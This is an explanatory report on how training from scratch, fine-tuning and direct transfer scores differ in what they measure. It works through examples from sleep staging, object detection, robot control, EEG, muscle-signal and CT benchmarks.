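# Training from scratch, fine-tuning and direct transfer as tests of generalisation across datasets

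## The three protocols and the quantities they yield

Training from scratch, fine-tuning and direct transfer are three ways of testing a machine-learning model on a dataset. A model trained from scratch learns only from that dataset. A fine-tuned model trains first on other data and then on the dataset. In direct transfer, the model trains only on other data and is then tested on the dataset. Researchers use all three in fields from computer vision to sleep medicine. The resulting scores measure different things, even when a results table lists them in the same column.

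A neural network computes its output from a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to bring the outputs closer to the labels, which are the correct answers supplied with the training examples. An untrained network starts from random weights, so its outputs are useless. To check that a network has done more than memorise answers, researchers divide a dataset into a training split, from which the network learns, and a test split, on which they score it. The target dataset is the one whose test split supplies the score. A source dataset is one the network trains on before it is trained or tested on the target. This earlier training is called pretraining, and it produces pretrained weights.

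### Why a high score on one dataset may not carry over

A dataset reflects the habits of the people who collected and labelled it. Sleep staging, for example, is the task of assigning each 30 seconds of a night's recording (brain waves, eye movements, sometimes muscle activity) to one of five sleep stages, and its datasets differ widely. *RobustSleepNet* (Guillot and Thorey, 2021) used eight of them. The recordings had between three and fifteen channels, and the sleepers' average age ranged from 35 to 81 across datasets. Some clinics had scored the nights by the current manual and others by an older one. Even under one manual, human scorers agree only about 83% of the time. A dataset's label convention is the set of rules and customs for what counts as a correct answer. A random split of one dataset puts the same equipment, kind of patient and label convention in both the training and test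 sets, so a good test score cannot show how much the model depends on them.

Networks pick up such regularities easily. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) used modern neural networks to repeat a 2011 experiment in which simple classifiers had to name the dataset an image came from. With three large, varied image collections, a network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of images it had not trained on. Other researchers have since applied the same test to licence-plate photographs and to 15 public collections of brain scans, according to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026). The result shows that these cues exist, but it doesn't prove that a model trained for some other purpose will use them.

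*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) gives a toy example in which a network learns to tell cats from automobiles, and every automobile in the training images has a small white square in one corner. The network scored 98.0% on test images with the square and 63.0% on clean images, which lacked it. A network trained without the square scored 86.5% on the clean images.

Real data can produce drops of a similar size. *Dreem Open Datasets* (2019) compared recordings of healthy sleepers with recordings of sleep-apnoea patients, using F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and false detections. When tested on patients, a network trained from scratch on patients scored 88.3, while the same design trained on healthy sleepers scored 62.6. The loss was far smaller in the opposite direction. When tested on healthy sleepers, a network trained on healthy sleepers scored 89.9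 and one trained on patients scored 84.8. This asymmetry was not apparent from the two within-dataset scores, 88.3 and 89.9.

### How each protocol runs

| Protocol | Starting weights | Data used for training | Target labels used in training? | Test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training from scratch | Random | Target training split | Yes | Target test split |
| Fine-tuning | Pretrained | Source data, then target training split | Yes | Target test split |
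| Direct transfer | Pretrained, then left unchanged | Source data only | No | Target test split |

Guillot and Thorey ran all three protocols with one architecture. For direct transfer, they trained on seven datasets and tested on the eighth, repeating this with each dataset as the target. For training from scratch, they split the target dataset into three or five parts, trained on all but one and tested on the remaining part, repeating this until each part had been tested once. They kept all nights from one person in the same part, because recognising a sleeper from training could have improved the network's results. Fine-tuning used the same splits but started from the direct-transfer weights, with a learning rate one tenth as large.

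Sleep researchers were already using the term "direct transfer" in 2019, for instance in *Towards More Accurate Automatic Sleep Staging via Deep Transfer Learning*. Many computer-vision papers instead use "zero-shot cross-dataset transfer", as in the full title of *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation* (2019).

### Three scores and three differences

Let S be the from-scratch score, F the fine-tuned score and D the direct-transfer score, all on the same target test split. Subtracting them in pairs gives:

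- pretraining gain = F − S
- adaptation gain = F − D
- transfer gap = S − D

In an invented example with S = 80, F = 86 and D = 62, the pretraining gain (F − S) is 6, the adaptation gain (F − D) is 24 and the transfer gap (S − D) is 18. The adaptation gain is the sum of the other two, so any two of these quantities determine the third.

The pretraining gain measures what the source data added for a model that was also trained on the target's labels. It does not measure how well the model would do without those labels. In the example, the gain would still be 6 if D were 20. The gain can also be negative. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *EMG-FM-Bench*, compared pretrained models with randomly initialised copies on 19 datasets of electrical muscle signals. Pretraining raised the average accuracy of one model, Chronos-2-B, from 40.4% to 56.5%, but lowered that of another, MOMENT-B, from 57.3%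 to 46.8%, a gain of −10.5 points.

Subtracting the from-scratch score from the fine-tuned score isolates the gain from pretraining only if both models had the same architecture and the same target data. *Deep transfer learning for automated single-lead EEG sleep staging* (Van Der Aar, Van Den Ende and colleagues, 2024) reports a case where the amount of target data differed. On apnoea patients recorded from an electrode pair absent from the source data, both models reached a kappa of 0.70 (kappa measures agreement with human scorers beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The difference is zero, but the fine-tuned model had trained on half as many target patients, so pretraining had in effect replaced the other half.

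The adaptation gain compares a pretrained model's performance before and after training on the target's labels. For a clinic that already has a pretrained model, it measures the benefit of labelling its own recordings. It doesn't show whether the model learned about the new equipment, the new patients or just the local label convention, or whether pretraining was worthwhile. In *Longitudinal cardiorespiratory wearable sleep staging in the home*, training on target data raised a heart-signal model's accuracy by 8.4 points, from 66.9% to 75.3%, but this doesn't show whether a network trained from scratch on the same recordings would have done as well. The gain also depends heavily on the target. In the 2019 sleep-transfer study, fine-tuning one network design added between 5.7 and 62.2 points of accuracy across three target datasets.

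The transfer gap, S − D, compares a model trained only on target data with one that had no target labels. It depends on both how well the source data fit the target and how much target data the from-scratch model had to learn from, so a small gap may mean good transfer or a poor from-scratch model. Guillot and Thorey found both positive and negative gaps. On CAP, a dataset made up mostly of patients with sleep disorders, S was 71.8, F was 73.8 and D was 64.9, a gap of 6.9. On a dataset of only 25 nights from healthy sleepers, the scores were 81.6, 85.1 and 84.4, so direct transfer beat training from scratch by 2.8 points, probably because S was limited by the small amount of data.

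These quantities are comparable only when they are computed with the same metric. Guillot and Thorey recomputed the healthy-to-apnoea result from *Dreem Open Datasets* with an F1 that counts all five sleep stages equally, and got 79.4 for training from scratch and 43.4 for direct transfer. This widened the transfer gap from 25.7 to 36.0 with no change in the network.

### Between direct transfer and full fine-tuning

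Direct transfer uses no target labels, while full fine-tuning uses the whole target training split and may change every weight. Two common protocols fall between these. A linear probe freezes the pretrained network and uses target labels to train only a simple classifier on the internal features the network computes for each example. Few-shot fine-tuning updates the network, but uses only a handful of labelled target examples.

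Van Der Aar and colleagues measured how performance changed with the number of patients used for fine-tuning. For the apnoea patients just described, kappa was 0.53 under direct transfer, 0.65 after fine-tuning on six patients, 0.67 after twelve and 0.70 after twenty-four. Most of the gain came from the first six. For each fine-tuned model, they used six more patients to decide when to stop training.

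The protocols are ordered by how much target data they use, but scores do not always rise in that order. In the muscle-signal benchmark, a linear probe on MOMENT-B reached 52.2%, compared with 46.8% for full fine-tuning. For the smaller MOMENT-S, fine-tuning did better, reaching 60.1% compared with 41.9% for the probe. Direct transfer can also beat a linear probe when the probe has few labelled images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced the image-and-text model CLIP, compared a classifier that used only class names, with no labelled target images, to a linear probe trained on labelled images. Both used the same CLIP features. Averaged over 20 datasets, the probe needed four images per class to match the classifier that used only names, probably because a class name specifies the concept directly, whereas a single photograph contains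 many things the label might refer to.

*Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found across 10 datasets that the choice of pretrained model mattered most, and that many elaborate few-shot methods had a negligible practical advantage over simply fine-tuning all the weights.

A few-shot score needs to be compared with the score of a model trained from scratch on the same data. *Online decoding of rat self-paced locomotion speed from EEG* (2026) compared pretrained decoders fine-tuned on 10% of a new recording session with decoders trained from scratch on that same 10%, and with others trained from scratch on 80% of the session. Comparing them only with the 80% decoders would have mixed the benefit of pretraining with the disadvantage of having fewer labels.

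### One name, several procedures

"Zero-shot" is the most ambiguous term. In object recognition it traditionally refers to classes not seen in training, and *CAST* (2026) still uses it for extending a classifier to such classes. The CLIP paper noted this usage and deliberately widened it to unseen datasets. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) applies the term to datasets excluded from training, even though the model was trained on the same tasks, so its usage matches direct transfer as defined above.

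For language models, "zero-shot" usually describes the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, calls a test zero-shot when the prompt contains an instruction and no worked examples. This definition does not specify what the model read during pretraining, and the paper describes "zero-shot transfer" as a potentially ambiguous term. Its "few-shot" can also mislead, because it means putting examples, typically 10 to 100, in the prompt without changing any weights, whereas few-shot fine-tuning does change them.

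The "direct network transfer" that Zhang, Wilson and Mihalcea (2018) describe in *Direct Network Transfer* is a form of fine-tuning rather than direct transfer. They start with a pretrained network that turns sentences into vectors, and continue training it on the target dataset until the similarity between two vectors matches the human rating for that pair of sentences. They call this "direct" because it adds no extra output layer. Their name for direct transfer is "unsupervised evaluation". They also tabulated how earlier papers had used two standard benchmarks, and found that several had trained a classifier on the target's labels for one benchmark but used no labels for the other.

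Other labels are misleading in less obvious ways. Van Der Aar and colleagues call their direct-transfer condition "pre-training". Despite its name, the "re-training" regime in *Task Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning-Based NAS Agents Through Transfer Learning* (Cassimon, Mercelis and Mets, 2024) starts from pretrained weights, and it differs from the paper's fine-tuning regime only in running ten times as long on the target. The "held-out" column in *EMG-FM-Bench* refers to new users within the same datasets.

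*A Language-Guided Multimodal Foundation Model* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) presents METIS, a model pretrained on more than 70,000 hours of brain recordings, and reports eight experiments under "cross-dataset transfer", a heading that covers two training procedures. Some competing networks started from random weights and were trained in full on the source dataset. The networks of METIS and the other pretrained models stayed frozen, and only a linear classifier was trained, also on the source dataset. No model used target labels, so every result is a D, including those for networks "trained from scratch" and for "linear probes". In one experiment, the source was a sleep dataset of 100 people. METIS scored 94.0 on the target and the best competitor 73.1, where guessing gives 50. That competitor had no pretraining and all its weights were trained on those 100 people, so the 20.9-point gap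 reflects unequal data and training procedures as well as any merit in the design of METIS.

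## What training from scratch measures

A model trained from scratch starts from random weights and learns only from the training split of the target dataset. Researchers usually set aside a validation split to compare settings such as the learning rate and to decide when to stop training. They score the model on the test split only after making these choices. Different random starting weights produce slightly different models, so careful researchers repeat the whole run and report the average score.

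Some studies don't use a separate validation split. *StarVLA* (2026), a codebase for building robot-control models, evaluated its models on a benchmark's own test tasks every 10,000 training steps and reported the earliest version with the best average score. This makes the reported score somewhat too high, because the chosen version's lead is partly luck.

The from-scratch score, S, measures how well one architecture learns a dataset from that dataset's own examples, under one training recipe. It doesn't measure performance on other datasets, and neither does any other score from a test split that resembles the training split. For example, *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs of robot-control network on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The design that generates a short video of the near future before choosing a movement succeeded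 in 91.3% of trials, and the design that skips this step to save time succeeded in 91.8%. *iWAM* (2026) compared the same two kinds of design on unseen tasks and environments, and found that the kind that skips the video did much worse.

The main use of S is as a control. The pretraining gain is F − S, so anything that holds S down makes pretraining look better. Let S* be the score that the same architecture would reach from random weights with a well-chosen recipe. Then

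F − S = (F − S*) + (S* − S).

The source data account only for F − S*. The remainder, S* − S, comes from a badly run control.

### Controls that stop too early

The best-known example comes from object detection, in which a network draws a box around every object in a photograph and names it. For years, researchers took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it on a detection dataset. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) trained the same detector on COCO, which has about 118,000 training images, with and without ImageNet pretraining. Otherwise, only the length of training on COCO varied. The scores are average precision, where 100 is perfect.

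| Training steps on COCO | From scratch (S) | Fine-tuned (F) | Pretraining gain (F − S) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 3.5 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 | 1.3 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 0.3 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 0.2 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 | −0.2 |

The shortest schedule was a normal one for fine-tuning, and a study that used it for both models would have shown a 3.5-point gain from ImageNet pre-training. The pattern was the same with a larger network, where pre-training raised the score by 3.6 points on the shortest schedule and lowered it by 0.5 on the longest.

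A pretrained network already has features for edges and textures, whereas a randomly initialised one must learn them from the target images. The from-scratch model can reasonably be given three times as many steps on COCO, because the pretrained model has already trained on ImageNet. The longest COCO schedule involves about 8.5 million image views, and ImageNet pretraining involves about 128 million. COCO images are larger and contain more objects, so the true difference is smaller than these counts suggest.

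The control also needed a technical fix. Detectors of the time used batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using averages over the batch of images it processes together. Detection images are so large that only a few fit in memory, which makes these averages unreliable. A fine-tuned network can avoid the problem by keeping the averages from pretraining, but a randomly initialised network has none. He and colleagues therefore replaced batch normalisation in both models with a method that works for small batches. Without that change, the control would have done badly for a reason unrelated to what a network learns from ImageNet.

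Some gains from pretraining remain even when the from-scratch model gets more training steps or settings better suited to it. On PASCAL VOC, a detection dataset with about 15,000 training images, the fine-tuned model scored 82.7 after 18,000 steps, while the from-scratch model scored 77.6 after 144,000. With 1,000 COCO images, the scores were 9.9 and 3.5. Those runs used settings chosen for the pretrained model. When He and colleagues tuned the settings for the from-scratch model instead, its score rose to 5.4. The choice of settings therefore accounted for about 2 points of the 6.4-point gap, leaving 4.5.

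Pretraining can help little even when the target dataset is small. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 networks on 12 image-classification datasets. ImageNet pretraining helped very little on two small datasets whose classes differ only in details. They concluded that ImageNet features transfer poorly to such fine-grained distinctions.

### Controls with a weaker recipe

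Robot control is a more extreme case. By 2022, several groups had pretrained image networks on photographs or on videos of people handling objects, and shown that robots learned better with these networks than with ones trained from scratch. In *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiments with one change to the networks trained from scratch. They shifted each training image by a small random amount, a form of data augmentation (artificial variation of the training examples) that was standard in some other branches of robot learning.

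In one experiment, a simulated robot hand learned from 100 demonstrations per task. The from-scratch network succeeded in 19.4% of trials without the random shifts and 63.1% with them. The best pretrained network, R3M, reached 64.0% with its weights frozen, so the shifts reduced its apparent advantage from 44.6 percentage points to 0.9. On a real robot arm that had to pick up an object, the improved from-scratch network succeeded in 55% of trials and the best pretrained network in 35%, though with only 20 trials for each of two training runs.

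Pretraining still helped in the simulated-hand experiment, but only after fine-tuning with the same random shifts. R3M then reached 80.5%, 17.4 points above the improved control. Fine-tuning without the shifts lowered its score to 55.5%. R3M's lead can't be credited to pretraining alone, because R3M has 50 layers and the control had only a few. After fine-tuning with the shifts, one of the other two pretrained networks reached 65.0%, only 1.9 points above the improved control, and the other reached 31.1%.

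Hansen and colleagues suspected that the benchmarks were partly responsible. The simulated scenes looked nearly the same in training and testing, so a small network may have learned all it needed from the demonstrations, leaving little benefit from pretraining on a wide range of images. Their own test of altered scenes doesn't support this explanation for frozen networks. When they randomised the colours of the robot and its surroundings, a network trained from scratch with random colour changes scored 53.1 out of 100, while the best pretrained network scored 37.2.

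### Random weights can misrank architectures

Researchers who design architectures often prefer to train from scratch because it gives every design the same data. Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) showed in *Never Train from Scratch* that the resulting ranking can still mislead. They studied Long Range Arena, a benchmark of long sequences that includes nested arithmetic expressions, film reviews fed in letter by letter and images fed in pixel by pixel. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, had done poorly on it, which was a major reason researchers invented alternatives such as S4, which passes a running summary along the sequence.

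Amos and colleagues first trained the network to fill in a hidden part of each training sequence, then trained it on the labels as usual. They call this self-pretraining. It uses only the target training split, so it still counts as training from scratch under this report's definition, which depends on the data used.

| Average accuracy on six tasks | Transformer | S4 | S4's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
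| Labels only | 74.3% | 86.1% | 11.8 points |
| Self-pretraining, then labels | 86.2% | 86.8% | 0.5 points |

The leads are calculated from unrounded scores. Most of S4's advantage was a better starting point, which the Transformer could acquire through self-pretraining on the same training examples. Self-pretraining takes extra computation, but Amos and colleagues had trained the label-only models until their validation scores stopped improving, and the benefit also held when both approaches had equal computing time. Self-pretraining also helped S4 where the task was hardest, raising its accuracy from 67.8% to 87.1% on sequences of about 65,000 pixels.

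The label-only ranking was a poor guide to which architecture would do best after pretraining, but it remains correct for anyone training on labels alone.

### EBench and the benchmarks that seem to need no pretraining

In *EBench*, Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used from-scratch controls to test benchmarks as well as models. They reasoned that a benchmark on which pretraining makes no difference cannot show which model has the better pretraining.

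EBench consists of 26 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot on a moving base. Some require fetching and placing objects, some have many stages, and some demand sub-centimetre precision. The training split contains 6,600 demonstrations totalling 91.4 hours. The 510 test episodes use objects, scene textures and instruction wordings that do not occur in training. The models are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Most have a large component called a backbone, pretrained on images and text from the web, and a smaller part that produces the movements. Developers then usually pretrain the whole model on demonstrations from many robots.

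Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the released versions of XVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5 on EBench. They also trained the same architectures from what they describe as random weights, and added Fast-WAM, which has no version pretrained on robot data. For two older benchmarks, LIBERO and the harder half of RoboTwin 2.0, they took scores from other papers. The table gives success rates in per cent, with their labels.

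| Model | EBench, from scratch | EBench, pretrained | LIBERO, from scratch | LIBERO, pretrained | RoboTwin Hard, from scratch | RoboTwin Hard, pretrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XVLA | 15.7 | 24.7 | – | 98.1 | – | – |
| π0 | 24.8 | 34.4 | 95.7 | 94.1 | 88.8 | 58.4 |
| π0.5 | 15.9 | 41.0 | – | 96.9 | – | 76.8 |
| Fast-WAM | 25.0 | – | 97.6 | – | 91.8 | – |

On EBench, pretraining raised XVLA's score by 9.0 points, π0's by 9.6 and π0.5's by 25.1. π0 scored 8.9 points higher than π0.5 when both were trained from scratch, but 6.6 points lower after pretraining. On LIBERO, the from-scratch π0 scored slightly higher than the pretrained one, and on RoboTwin it scored 30 points higher. Gao and colleagues concluded that EBench gives the clearest evidence of what pretraining contributes.

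The gains on EBench are the most reliable numbers in the table, since one group measured both the pretrained and the randomly initialised models with the same data. But that group also trained every model for the same 200,000 steps, and equal training length is what misled detection researchers before 2018. The pretrained models were better at the end of training than at earlier checkpoints, so the randomly initialised ones may well have needed more steps. Longer training could have reduced the 25.1-point gain.

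It is also unclear what pretraining improved. The fine-tuned π0.5 succeeded in 44.9% of episodes that resembled its training data and 41.0% of test episodes, so most of its failures had little to do with unfamiliar objects or scenes. Gao and colleagues give from-scratch scores only for the test episodes. Pretraining may have helped the models cope with novelty, or just helped them learn difficult tasks from a few hundred demonstrations each.

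The comparisons on LIBERO and RoboTwin are much weaker, because their "from scratch" models did not start from random weights. The π0 scores of 95.7% and 88.8% belong to a model from StarVLA that follows π0's design. *EBench* describes it as trained from random initialisation, but *StarVLA* reports that it started from Qwen3-VL-4B, a publicly released vision-language model. It lacked only the pretraining on robot data. Yuan and colleagues also built Fast-WAM on a pretrained model, the video generator Wan2.2-5B.

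The 30-point lead on RoboTwin is therefore one pretrained model's lead over another. One had a backbone about a year newer than π0 itself, and the other had robot pretraining. They also came from different codebases, so the lead cannot be attributed to any single difference. When the rest of the model stayed the same, however, robot pretraining raised RoboTwin scores. Yuan and colleagues list results with and without it for two other robot models, both built on the same video generator. Motus averaged 87.8% with robot pretraining and 77.3% without. In uncluttered scenes, LingBot-VA scored 92.9% with it and 80.6% without.

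On LIBERO, the 1.6-point difference between the supposedly pretrained and unpretrained models is too small to interpret. *StarVLA-α* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used the same codebase and reported an average of 98.1% for the same π0-style design, although its scores on the four parts of LIBERO average only 97.3%. Both figures differ from 95.7% by at least 1.6 points.

LIBERO seems to be close to its ceiling, since every score in the table lies between 94.1% and 98.1%. Its standard protocol gives the model 50 demonstrations of each task and then tests it on the same tasks. Such a benchmark can reveal faulty code, show whether a design can learn from demonstrations, and compare designs as long as their scores stay below the ceiling. It can't show how much a model learned elsewhere, because the training split supplies nearly everything the test requires, so a pretraining gain near zero is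 no evidence that pretraining is useless. When Yuan and colleagues had a real robot fold towels, π0.5 with robot pretraining had the highest success rate and the shortest completion time of all the models. Without that pretraining, it did much worse than the main versions of Fast-WAM.

### What "from scratch" can mean

The mislabelled π0 row shows why the definition of "from scratch" matters. Researchers use the term for at least three starting points, and the difference between the fine-tuned and from-scratch scores measures something different for each.

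| Starting point | Example | What the difference from a fine-tuned score measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All weights random, training on target labels only | The controls of He and colleagues and Hansen and colleagues | The benefit of all source data |
| All weights random, training first on unlabelled target examples and then on labels | Self-pretraining in Amos and colleagues, who do not call it "from scratch" | The benefit of source data beyond what the target examples can teach without labels |
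| Backbone pretrained on web or video data, no robot data | *StarVLA* and Fast-WAM, as listed in *EBench* | The benefit of robot data alone |

The term can also describe a model that never trains on the target, as in the METIS comparison of brain-signal models.

Even the EBench gains are ambiguous on this point. Gao and colleagues describe their own from-scratch models as randomly initialised, but they describe the StarVLA model the same way. The 25.1-point gain measures robot pretraining alone if their π0.5 kept its vision-language backbone, but robot and web pretraining together if every weight was random.

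Adding robot pretraining to an already pretrained model can lower its scores. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Qwen3-VL backbone on each benchmark, both directly and after an extra stage of pretraining on robot data. With the full RoboTwin training data, direct fine-tuning scored 88.2%. Pretraining first on InternData-A1, a collection that includes some of the same robots, gave 88.6%, while Open X-Embodiment, a large mixture of data from other robots, gave 83.6%. On RoboCasa-GR1, a set of 24 tasks for a humanoid robot, direct fine-tuning scored 53.8%, compared with 35.4% after pretraining on InternData-A1 and 27.8% after Open X-Embodiment. A model trained from random initialisation might have scored below all of these, and compared with that baseline, the same fine-tuned models would have shown a gain from pretraining.

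## What fine-tuning measures

The last layer of a pretrained network produces outputs for the original task, such as forecasts of the next value in a series. Before fine-tuning, researchers therefore usually replace it with a new layer, called the head, which starts from random weights. The rest of the network is called the backbone. Training on the target labels then adjusts the head and, in most cases, the backbone too. Researchers' choices during this process affect the fine-tuned score, F.

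### Choices that change the score

Researchers first decide which weights to change. Full fine-tuning changes all of them, and a linear probe changes only the head. Parameter-efficient methods freeze nearly all the pretrained weights and train a small number of added ones. *Exploring Cross-Modal Flows for Few-Shot Learning* (Jiang, Wang and Chen, 2025) describes three kinds for CLIP, the image-and-text model. Prompt tuning replaces the hand-written words around a class name, such as "a photo of", with learned vectors. An adapter is a small trainable layer placed after the frozen image network. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds small trainable matrices inside the network.

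Researchers disagree about when to use each fine-tuning method. The 2025 survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* recommends parameter-efficient methods for small datasets, LoRA for mid-sized ones and full fine-tuning for large ones. But Luo and colleagues found little improvement over full fine-tuning, even with few labels. They attribute its success to tiny changes spread across all the weights, which preserve most of what the network learned in pretraining.

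The choice of fine-tuning method can also change which model looks best. In the muscle-signal benchmark EMG-FM-Bench, Wu and colleagues compared a linear probe with full fine-tuning for nine pretrained models on 19 datasets. Full fine-tuning was more accurate in 136 of the 171 comparisons, and its average advantage across all 171 was 13.3 percentage points. The same model ranked first under both methods on only one of the 19 datasets, so a ranking means little unless every model was fine-tuned with the same method.

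The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, matters most when labels are scarce. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned an image network on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite photographs of land, with one labelled image per class. Across ten random draws of those images, the best learning rate for the backbone varied 25-fold, and the best number of passes through the data ranged from 15 to 40. Nine combinations of settings gave accuracies between 42.5% and 71.0% when averaged over 50 draws. Combining the predictions of models trained with different settings gave 70.7%, close to the best of the nine.

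Many few-shot studies avoid this problem by choosing the settings on a large validation set from the target dataset. Luo and colleagues object that someone with only five labelled images per class has no such set. Using such a set also makes the reported F depend on many more target labels than "five-shot" suggests.

### The pretraining gain in paired runs

A high F can come from good pretrained weights, a good architecture or plentiful target labels. As Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, fine-tuning and training from scratch minimise the same error on the same target examples. They differ only in the starting weights. A large network can fit its training examples in many ways, and the starting weights influence which one it learns.

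EMG-FM-Bench isolates this influence with paired runs. For each of the nine models, Wu and colleagues trained one copy from the pretrained weights and another with a randomly initialised backbone. Both copies had the same architecture, head, data splits and rule for choosing the final version. Training lasted up to 50 passes through the data and ended early if the validation score stopped improving. The table gives average accuracy over the 19 datasets, in per cent.

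| Model | Linear probe | Fine-tuned (F) | From scratch (S) | Pretraining gain (F − S) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MOMENT-S | 41.9 | 60.1 | 57.4 | 2.7 |
| Chronos-2-B | 29.4 | 56.5 | 40.4 | 16.1 |
| Chronos-2-S | 28.1 | 54.3 | 38.2 | 16.1 |
| MOMENT-B | 52.2 | 46.8 | 57.3 | −10.5 |
| UniTS | 26.2 | 40.2 | 37.9 | 2.3 |
| Lag-Llama | 21.6 | 38.0 | 42.6 | −4.6 |
| TimesFM | 29.4 | 37.9 | 31.6 | 6.3 |
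| PatchTST | 20.2 | 30.1 | 30.7 | −0.6 |
| BRANT | 18.2 | 22.8 | 20.8 | 2.0 |

Pretraining raised accuracy in 106 of the 171 pairs, or 62.0%, and the average gain was 3.3 points. MOMENT-S had the highest F, but little of it came from pretraining, since the model scored 57.4% without pretraining. The two Chronos-2 models had lower fine-tuned scores but gains about six times as large. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between F and the gain was only 0.43.

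BRANT is the only one of the nine models pretrained purely on electrical signals from the body, about a terabyte of recordings from inside the brain. It is also the largest, with over 500 million weights. It still had the lowest score after fine-tuning and a gain of only 2.0 points, so neither model size nor related pretraining data guaranteed that pretraining would be useful for muscle signals.

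As with the COCO detectors, a shared recipe can still suit one starting point better than the other. The clearest example in the table is MOMENT-B, which did better with a linear probe than with full fine-tuning. Its pretrained features were evidently more useful than its F suggests, and full fine-tuning under this recipe made them worse. But the recipe doesn't explain the whole deficit, because the probe's 52.2% is still 5.1 points below training from scratch. Wu and colleagues say they wanted to compare the two starting points under one shared procedure, and did not look for each model's best possible score.

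### More labels can raise or lower the gain

The pretraining gain also depends on how many target labels both models receive. Two studies from 2026 measured this and found opposite trends.

In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) introduced EEG-Arena, a benchmark of 57 tasks from 23 datasets of EEG, the brain's electrical activity recorded from the scalp. The tasks include sleep staging, recognising emotions and detecting imagined movements. In one experiment, they paired each of ten pretrained models with a randomly initialised copy of the same architecture. They trained both on 2%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the target training labels, keeping the validation and test sets the same. They scored two-class tasks by balanced accuracy and the rest by macro-F1, both of which give rare classes as much weight as common ones.

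The mean gain from pretraining was 0.4 points with 2% of the labels and 8.2 points with all of them. Pretraining helped all ten models once they had at least 25% of the labels. Chen, Peng and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches general features of brain signals, and that a model needs enough labels to connect those features to a particular task. They also argue that pretrained models can outperform others when labels are limited, because eight of the ten were ahead after one pass through the data. But a lead early in training is different from a lead with few labels, and the 0.4-point gain is weak evidence of a lead with few labels.

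Jiang and Veeraraghavan (2026), in *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks*, studied segmentation of CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images. In segmentation, a network marks every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) that belongs to an organ or tumour. They pretrained the same network on 10,412 unlabelled scans with several methods, then fine-tuned each version. They measured performance with the Dice score, which is 1 when the network's outline matches the expert's exactly and 0 when the two don't overlap. The table compares training from scratch with SMIT, the best pretraining method, which hides parts of each scan and trains the network to fill them in. The smaller training sets appear to have had 40 scans for organs and 100 for lung tumours.

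| Task | Training set | From scratch (S) | SMIT, fine-tuned (F) | Pretraining gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abdominal organs | Smaller | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Abdominal organs | 100 scans | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Lung tumours | Smaller | 0.61 | 0.725 | 0.115 |
| Lung tumours | 350 scans | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.07 |

For organs, the gain shrank by more than half, and Jiang and Veeraraghavan concluded that enough labelled scans can make up for a lack of pretraining. With 100 scans, most pretraining methods scored between 0.85 and 0.87, but one that trains the network to recognise how a scan has been rotated reached only 0.83, barely above training from scratch. They stressed that pretrained models kept a clear advantage for tumours. But the tumour gain also fell, from 0.115 to 0.07, because the extra labels improved the from-scratch model by 0.05 and barely changed the pretrained model's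 score.

One explanation would fit both studies. With almost no labels, the new head learns very little, so pretrained and randomly initialised models both do little better than guess. With very many labels, the from-scratch model can learn most of what pretraining would have supplied. The gain from pretraining would then be largest somewhere in between, and whether it grows or shrinks as labels are added would depend on the range a study covers. The EEG tasks may lie in the range where the gain grows, and organ segmentation in the range where it shrinks. The detection experiments on COCO may also lie in the second range, since a gain of several points with 1,000 images disappeared with the full 118,000. Tumours vary much more than organs in size, shape and position, so tumour segmentation would need more labels before the gain began to shrink.

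EEG labels also contain less information than CT labels. An EEG label is usually one word for a whole stretch of recording, while a labelled CT scan has a label for every voxel, and a single training crop in this study had about 885,000 voxels. Forty scans may therefore provide far more information for training than their number suggests.

Training length could matter too. Jiang and Veeraraghavan gave their smallest training sets, of 5 to 20 scans, three times as many passes as the larger ones, which partly makes up for having fewer examples. If the EEG models made the same number of passes at every label budget, those with 2% of the labels had a fiftieth as many weight updates as those with all the labels, and some pretrained models may not have had time to adapt. Neither study tested these explanations. Publishing F and S separately at each budget would help, because a mean gain of 0.4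 points could occur when both models are guessing or when both are doing well.

Pretraining on CT also helped with MRI, which uses magnetic fields instead of X-rays. It raised the Dice score for lung tumours on MRI from 0.625 to 0.79, a larger gain than for CT tumours, even though the source data contained no MRI scans.

### Measuring the gain in units of data

A five-point gain may be easy to get at one part of the scale and very hard at another. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) proposed expressing the benefit of pretraining as an amount of target data instead. They trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code, some from random weights and others after training on English text. They measured performance by the loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the characters that actually come next.

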